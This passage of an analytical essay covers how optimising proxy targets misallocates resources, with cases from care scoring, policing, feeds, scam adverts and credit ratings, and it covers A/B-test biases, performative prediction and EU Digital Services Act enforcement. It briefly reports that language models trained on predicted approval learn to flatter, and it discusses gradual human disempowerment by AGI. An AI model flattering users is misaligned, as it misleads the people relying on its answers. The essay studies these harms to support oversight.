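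*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) compares several such models. In these models, economic power shifts to AGI along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then rapidly, before levelling off. The rapid phase is faster where AGI can easily replace human labour. Taxation and cooperative ownership lower the level at which the curve settles. This supports the sceptics' view that policy can change the outcome, provided governments still want to adopt such policies. The curve does not show whether they will.

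Data on real economies mostly show how much work AI could do. *The Iceberg Index* (2025) simulates 151 million American workers with more than 32,000 skills in 3,000 counties, and estimates how much of each occupation's wage value comes from skills that AI can perform. GDP, income and unemployment explain less than 5% of the variation in this exposure, so ordinary statistics would give little warning of where it is high. The index doesn't predict whether or when employers will replace anyone. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) finds rapid AI adoption and concentrated investment, while labour projections point to workers changing roles more than to work disappearing. It predicts that people will move toward supervision, judgement and accountability. That would preserve human influence only if supervisors, unlike Critch's boards, kept the time and authority to overrule the software.

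*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's actual use of language models. It suggests that teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone before autonomous AI does. If such teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift from those values while people still hold the jobs, so employment figures would not show it. Studying individual conversations could reveal the drift among individual users, but not whether citizens are losing influence over their government.

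Duvenaud has pointed to a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much influence people are losing. Deciding what such an index should count is difficult. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human influence, to 1, for strong influence, and acknowledges that a single number doesn't show how influence is divided among people. A low score would mean only that people have little influence now. Their disempowerment is permanent only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence, which they might learn only by trying.

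## What the cases share, where they differ, and why correction is slow

Researchers have documented parts of this process in single systems, though not in a whole economy. In each of the seven cases below, a scarce resource went to recipients chosen partly by a measure that left out something people wanted.

| Case | Resource | Proxy target | What it omitted | Type of loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
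| Care programmes | Nurses' time | Predicted cost | Illness that doctors undertreat | Possible through past costs, but not shown |
| Predictive policing | Patrol time | Recorded crime | Crime that nobody records | Selective data, shown in models only |
| Social media feeds | Attention | Predicted engagement | Whether people value the posts | Selective data and supply response, size unknown |
| Scam adverts | Advertising space | Bid times predicted clicks | The seller's honesty | Clicks on scams bring more scams; takings can buy more adverts |
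| Made-for-advertising sites | Advertisers' budgets | Cheap, viewable showings | Whether the adverts sell anything | Reinvestment and supply response |
| Credit ratings | Investors' capital | Letter grades | Losses that arrive together in a slump | Supply response, with sales paying for more loans |
| Language models | Training and computing power | Predicted approval | Whether replies are true and useful | Training can amplify flattery; a loop through revenue is unproven |

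The faults came to light in different ways, and some corrections went much further than others.

| Case | How the fault was found | What was changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care programmes | Researchers compared scores with health records | The target, in a test | Excess illness among Black patients at equal scores fell 84% |
| Predictive policing | Simulations, journalists, an inspector general | Some US cities dropped the software | Britain is building new crime maps |
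| Social media feeds | Company tests, leaked documents, outside experiments | Facebook stopped rewarding angry reactions | Less misinformation, no less activity |
| Scam adverts | Leaked documents and regulators | Taiwan required identity checks | Fewer scams there; Meta's staff expected the harm to move abroad |
| Made-for-advertising sites | A study by the advertisers' trade body | Buyers moved to approved sellers | Measured share of spending fell from 15% to 0.39%, partly because the measure changed |
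| Credit ratings | Mass defaults | US bank rules dropped ratings; insurers' rules kept them | Life insurers' privately rated bonds grew tenfold |
| Language models | Complaints and checks after release | OpenAI withdrew an update and added tests | Later models still flatter, to very different degrees |

### Faults that repeat and faults that serve someone

The evidence for a feedback loop is stronger in some cases than in others, and the remedy depends on whether there is one. If the care score only repeats its error each year, a better target fixes most of the problem at the next scoring. A police force with a true loop would also have to deal with the records its old patrols created, and a platform with a true loop would still have publishers who learned to write for the old ranking.

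The cases also differ in who bears the loss. Advertisers were wasting their own money on useless websites, and cut that spending sharply within about two years. Predicted cost and engagement served the organisations that chose them as targets, and most of the harm fell on patients and users.

Nokhiz and colleagues trace bad optimisation to ignorance, error and putting short-term goals first. Evidence is often enough to correct ignorance, as it was with the care score's manufacturer, but Meta's staff already knew about the scam adverts. Seven cases can't establish a rule, but correction seems fastest when the person who controls the target is also harmed by the fault, or when fixing it costs almost nothing.

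### Trials that end too soon

The people in charge often have honest reasons to think the system is working. The reported measure is rising, and their data cover only the cases the system chose. They have usually also run an *A/B test* before launching a change, which gives the change to a random group of users and compares them with the rest.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities concluded about such tests. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run 10,000 to more than 100,000 of them a year, and a typical test lasts three days to three months. The companies care about results over a quarter or a year, so they extrapolate from the test results.

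This usually works. In 200 Netflix tests, the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Most of the experts thought that a benefit rarely turns into a harm later, or the reverse, but they named exceptions, including changes to the quality of content. Some of the evidence comes from *holdout groups*, users from whom a company withholds a change for a long time.

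| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removed some quality rules, such as those against clickbait, for a random group | More activity after a month | Less activity after two years |
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout group's after three months |
| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent fell at first | Time spent was higher after a year |

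Anyone who decided on the early figures would have chosen the clickbait. The experts' reassurance is also weaker than it sounds for the faults discussed here. A comparison at two months can't reveal a reversal that takes two years, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. Companies tend to end tests early when the effects are very large, so the long tests are not a fair sample. The later figures also still measure activity, so a change that made people miserable without driving them away would pass the test.

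*Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows how a short test can mislead even about activity. Suppose 100 casual and 100 keen users join a platform each month. Half the casual users and 90% of the keen ones stay from one month to the next, so the platform settles at 200 casual and 1,000 keen users. A new algorithm raises casual retention to 62% and lowers keen retention to 88%. In a one-month test on those 1,200 people, 1,004 stay instead of 1,000, so the change looks like a small success. In the long run, however, the casual group grows to 263 and the keen group shrinks to 833, a net loss of about 100 users. The test misses this because it counts every departure equally, although the keen users who leave would usually have stayed much longer than the casual ones.

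### Trials in which the two groups compete

A trial also goes wrong when its two groups affect each other, which statisticians call *interference*. Suppose a video platform has 1,000 places to fill and applies a new ranking rule to half its creators. Under the old rule, each showing earns 0.100 likes on average. The new rule gives higher scores, so the videos it ranks take 560 of the places, but it matches them to viewers less well, and each showing earns 0.095 likes on average.

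| | Showings | Likes per showing | Total likes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creators under the new rule | 560 | 0.095 | 53.2 |
| Creators under the old rule | 440 | 0.100 | 44.0 |
| Everyone under the new rule | 1,000 | 0.095 | 95.0 |
| Everyone under the old rule | 1,000 | 0.100 | 100.0 |

In the trial, creators under the new rule get 21% more likes. If the platform adopts the rule for everyone, likes fall by 5%. The treated creators gained by taking places from the others, which is no longer possible when everyone has the rule.

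The figure of 560 matches a real trial. *Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (Zhan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-day test of a new algorithm for promoted videos on Weixin Channels, a large Chinese platform, covering about a million videos. Half the creators in the ordinary trial had the new algorithm, and their videos received 56% of the showings. Comparing likes per showing would solve the problem in the invented example, but it failed on Weixin because the two sets of videos also reached different kinds of viewers.

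To find the true effect, the researchers had split viewers and creators into three sealed sections. One ran the ordinary trial, one used only the new algorithm and one used only the old. On one of three measures of engagement, the ordinary trial showed a significant gain, but comparing the other two sections showed a significant loss. On another measure, the trial showed a gain where the comparison showed no detectable effect. The drawbacks of sealing are that viewers have fewer videos to choose from and each section has fewer people to measure. Each section also held only a third of the market, so the comparison is a good benchmark but not an exact one.

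An experiment can correctly identify the direction of an effect but misestimate its size. Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments*, studied a change in guest fees on the rental site Airbnb. A guest who avoids a more expensive listing may book a cheaper one from the comparison group, and that booking then counts twice, as a loss for one group and a gain for the other. The researchers gave whole clusters of similar listings the same fee and estimated that this interference had produced 32.6% of the apparent effect on bookings.

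Groups that never compete may still share data. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) examined a trial that promoted recent content in only some countries. In the other countries, people engaged more with that content if their viewing habits overlapped more with those of the treated countries, which suggests that the old algorithm had learned from the new one's users. A bias that one algorithm creates can therefore spread to the group meant to reveal it, which makes an amplifying loop much harder to detect. A company can prevent this by training each algorithm only on data from the users it serves, but both algorithms then have less data to learn from, and this may weaken one more than the other.

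Even the sealed sections don't account for how suppliers respond. Zhan and colleagues treated the supply of videos as fixed, which is reasonable over eight days. But creators who change what they make will mostly do so after the launch, when there is no longer a comparison group.

### Retraining that settles in the wrong place

The usual response to changing behaviour is to retrain the model on new data and release it again. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed the results of this retraining when predictions influence the outcomes they predict. They call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. A *performatively optimal* model has the smallest error when every model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

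Their main example is a biased coin, which can be recast as two kinds of video. Without any influence, 70% of users would watch the first kind and 30% the second. The platform gives more prominence to videos it expects people to watch, and each point by which a prediction differs from 50% moves actual viewing another 0.2 points the same way. A model that predicts 70% therefore sees 74%. After retraining it predicts 74% and sees 74.8%, and the figures settle at 75%. In symbols,

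stable prediction = 50% + μ / (1 − ε)  optimal prediction = 50% + μ / (1 − 2ε)

where μ is the original lead of 20 points and ε is the influence of 0.2. At 75% the prediction is exactly right, and nothing in the data suggests changing it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare such a point to an echo chamber.

The optimal prediction is 83.3%. Viewing then rises only to 76.7%, so the prediction is too high, yet its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it has made viewers more one-sided and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. The prediction is optimal only in having the smallest error, which does not guarantee that anyone is better off.

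A stable point can also be the worst available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves this with a short formula that fits the library. Suppose the library stocks *s* units of books on a subject, up to a limit of 1. Demand *d* is then 0.8*s*, because readers borrow what they see. The stock is worth *s* × *d* − *s*²/2. If demand were fixed, the best stock would equal demand, so each year the library buys to match last year's demand.

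| Year | Stock | Demand that follows | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.192 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.123 |
| Long run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every decision makes things worse, even though it is the best response to the latest data. The only stable point is an empty shelf. An empty shelf would be best if demand were less than half the stock, so the librarian needs to know how strongly stock influences demand. A librarian who treats demand as fixed will not learn this from the yearly figures.

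Perdomo and colleagues show that stable and optimal models lie close together when a model has little influence on its data, under technical conditions on how errors are scored. Retraining may also never settle on one model. If a forecast of a clear road fills it with cars, the next forecast will predict heavy traffic and drivers will avoid the road, so the forecasts can alternate forever.

Miller and colleagues show that small influence does not guarantee a good result, but Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can still work when influence is large. If outcomes depend partly on something the model cannot change, such as a video's quality, penalizing large predictions lets retraining recover that signal. Suppose the measured outcome is quality plus three times the prediction. Plain retraining triples any error each round. With a penalty of 5, the error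 halves each round and predictions settle at a third of quality, so the videos are still ranked by quality.

That reassurance depends on the model influencing every item equally. For example, video A might have a quality of 1.0 and an influence of 0.5, while video B has a quality of 0.8 and an influence of 1.5. With a penalty of 1, Hardt's formula gives final predictions of 0.67 for A and 1.6 for B, so the lower-quality video ranks first. A stable signal may also be the wrong target, as medical cost was.

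Hardt offers a useful test. In the viewing example, predictions moved from 70% to 74% and then to 74.8%. The second step is a fifth of the first, so an analyst can infer that the influence is 0.2 and work back to the original 70%. This only works if nothing else changed between the two rounds.

### What keeps a known fault in place

Lost revenue is the most obvious obstacle to correction. If a company limits how much revenue a team's fixes may cost it, the team can make only the fixes that stay within that limit, however much harm the remaining faults do to other people. Suppliers that have built businesses around a rule also resist changes to it. Meta's Chinese advertising agencies earned commission on accounts that Meta's staff wanted to close, and life insurers hold bonds whose value to them depends on a generous grade.

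Some effects persist after the rule that caused them changes. People who began following activists while using X's ranked feed kept seeing those activists' posts in a chronological feed. In the police urn model, suppose the force starts discounting patrol discoveries when it has 120 records for one district and 80 for the other. It would need about 200 new records, split evenly between the districts, to bring the first district's share down from 60% to 55%.

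Control is also often divided. A hospital chooses which score to use, but the manufacturer sets the score's target and doesn't run the programme. With credit ratings, the agency sets the grade, the arranger designs the debt, the insurer buys it, and a regulator decides how much capital the insurer needs. Each can truthfully say that the fault lies partly with someone else. An agreement among competitors might help, but antitrust law restricts such agreements. Legal limits were also one reason the New Mexico judge took no action on infinite scroll.

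Outsiders also struggle to prove what a ranking is for. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) lists fifteen objectives that could make a platform's recommendations depart from independent advice, including selling its own products, earning advertising income and keeping users dependent. A user who sees an item at the top can't tell whether relevance or payment put it there. Platforms also shape rankings through continual small design choices, so a court seldom has a single act to examine.

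### What each remedy can reach

Changing the target helps when somebody can measure something closer to the goal, such as patients' chronic conditions instead of the cost of their care. But the old records remain, as do the suppliers that adapted to the old target, and the new target gives suppliers something else to imitate.

Deliberate exploration addresses selective data by testing some of the cases a system would reject. A lender might approve 50 randomly chosen applicants whom its model would refuse. If the model predicts that 30 will repay and 40 do, luck is an unlikely explanation, but the lender still bears the losses from ten defaults. *EvoAlloc* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in software that writes programs and must choose which ones to put through a resource-intensive test. The system fully tests a random 30% of the candidates it would have rejected.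 Without this step, wrongly rejected programs went undetected and the search performed worse. On a geometry task, final scores were similar at rates from 0 to 70%, but a 30% rate matched the baseline using the fewest resources. A hospital or a police force may want a much lower rate because its experiments can harm people. Exploration can't detect a wrong target, because it only collects more of the same measurement.

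Limits on the speed or share of reallocation work even when nobody knows what is wrong. In the example with activities X and Y, a ceiling of 60% on X's share would have kept average worth at 0.70 after 25 rounds instead of 0.54. If the worths of X and Y were swapped, making the target right, the same ceiling would have held average worth to 0.80 instead of 0.96. The gain and the loss are equal, so on average this ceiling helps only if the target is more likely to be wrong than right. The better argument for the ceiling is that it gives people time to find out whether the target is wrong, and that some losses are hard to reverse. A speed limit serves the same purpose by keeping the shift between reviews small enough that the target is still safe to follow. There is little field evidence on how either kind of limit performs.

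Outside audits can detect harm to people whose losses never appear in the owner's accounts, but auditors need data on outcomes as well as scores. Obermeyer and colleagues had both, so they could see what a calibration test missed. The owner may still ignore an audit's findings.

### The Digital Services Act in practice

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to adopt some of these remedies.

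- Each year they must assess *systemic risks*, including risks to children, health, elections and fundamental rights, and must consider how their ranking and advertising systems contribute. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks.
- An independent auditor, whom the platform pays, checks compliance every year.
- Approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks. The detailed rules for this took effect only in October 2025. Researchers also have a right to data that is already public on the platform.
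- Users must have at least one version of a recommended feed that does not rely on profiling them.

These duties can reveal faults that a company has no commercial reason to look for. But the company makes the first assessment itself, and an auditor can confirm that it followed a procedure without showing that its feed is harmless. Researchers can request data, but they can't make a platform keep a holdout group for two years or run a sealed trial.

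The duties first applied to the largest platforms in August 2023. The European Commission issued the first fine, €120 million against X, in December 2025. That case concerned misleading account verification, an inadequate archive of adverts and obstacles to researchers' access to public data, but not what X's ranking rewards.

Cases about design have taken longer. The Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and two years later issued a preliminary finding that features such as infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode". *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". The finding on "rabbit holes" followed in November 2026, nearly 1,000 days after the investigation began, which is enough time for a feed that retrains daily to change about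 1,000 times.

Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reports that Facebook and Instagram received a similar preliminary finding in July 2026. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) says the finding covered personalised recommendations as well as infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. With the December finding on scam adverts, the Commission had challenged both the feeds and the advertising of the largest social media companies. All of these findings were preliminary, so by early December 2026 they had shown what the Commission objects to, but not yet that the law can change a ranking target.

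A companion law, the Digital Markets Act, limits how the largest platforms may favour their own products in rankings. Franck and Peitz conclude that it protects certain choices and access rights but does not regulate the power to recommend as such.

### The case for leaving systems alone

Most changes to most platforms are probably fine. If short tests usually agree with long ones, requiring every change to wait a year would delay thousands of improvements to catch a few mistakes. Exploration gives some people a worse service on purpose, and sealed trials make the market smaller for everyone in them. Ranking and credit grades are also useful, since few people want to sort through every post or study every borrower.

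Regulators also rely on proxies. Japanese officials judged Meta by searching for scam adverts, and Meta learned to clean up the results of those searches. Strict rules for one company or country may move the harm to another. Someone must also choose the replacement target, which is a political decision when it means weighing less hostility between parties against a slightly worse experience for users, as in the six-month feed experiment.

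These objections are strong arguments against banning ranking or requiring one approved formula for every feed, but much weaker arguments against measurement. A company that withholds a change worth 0.5% from 1% of its users gives up 0.005% of the total benefit and has to maintain two versions. For a system that directs the attention of a billion people, that is a small sacrifice for learning two years later whether the change did harm, provided that someone also measures more than activity. Compulsory redesign should require stronger evidence, especially where the owner profits from the present target and the people harmed cannot leave.
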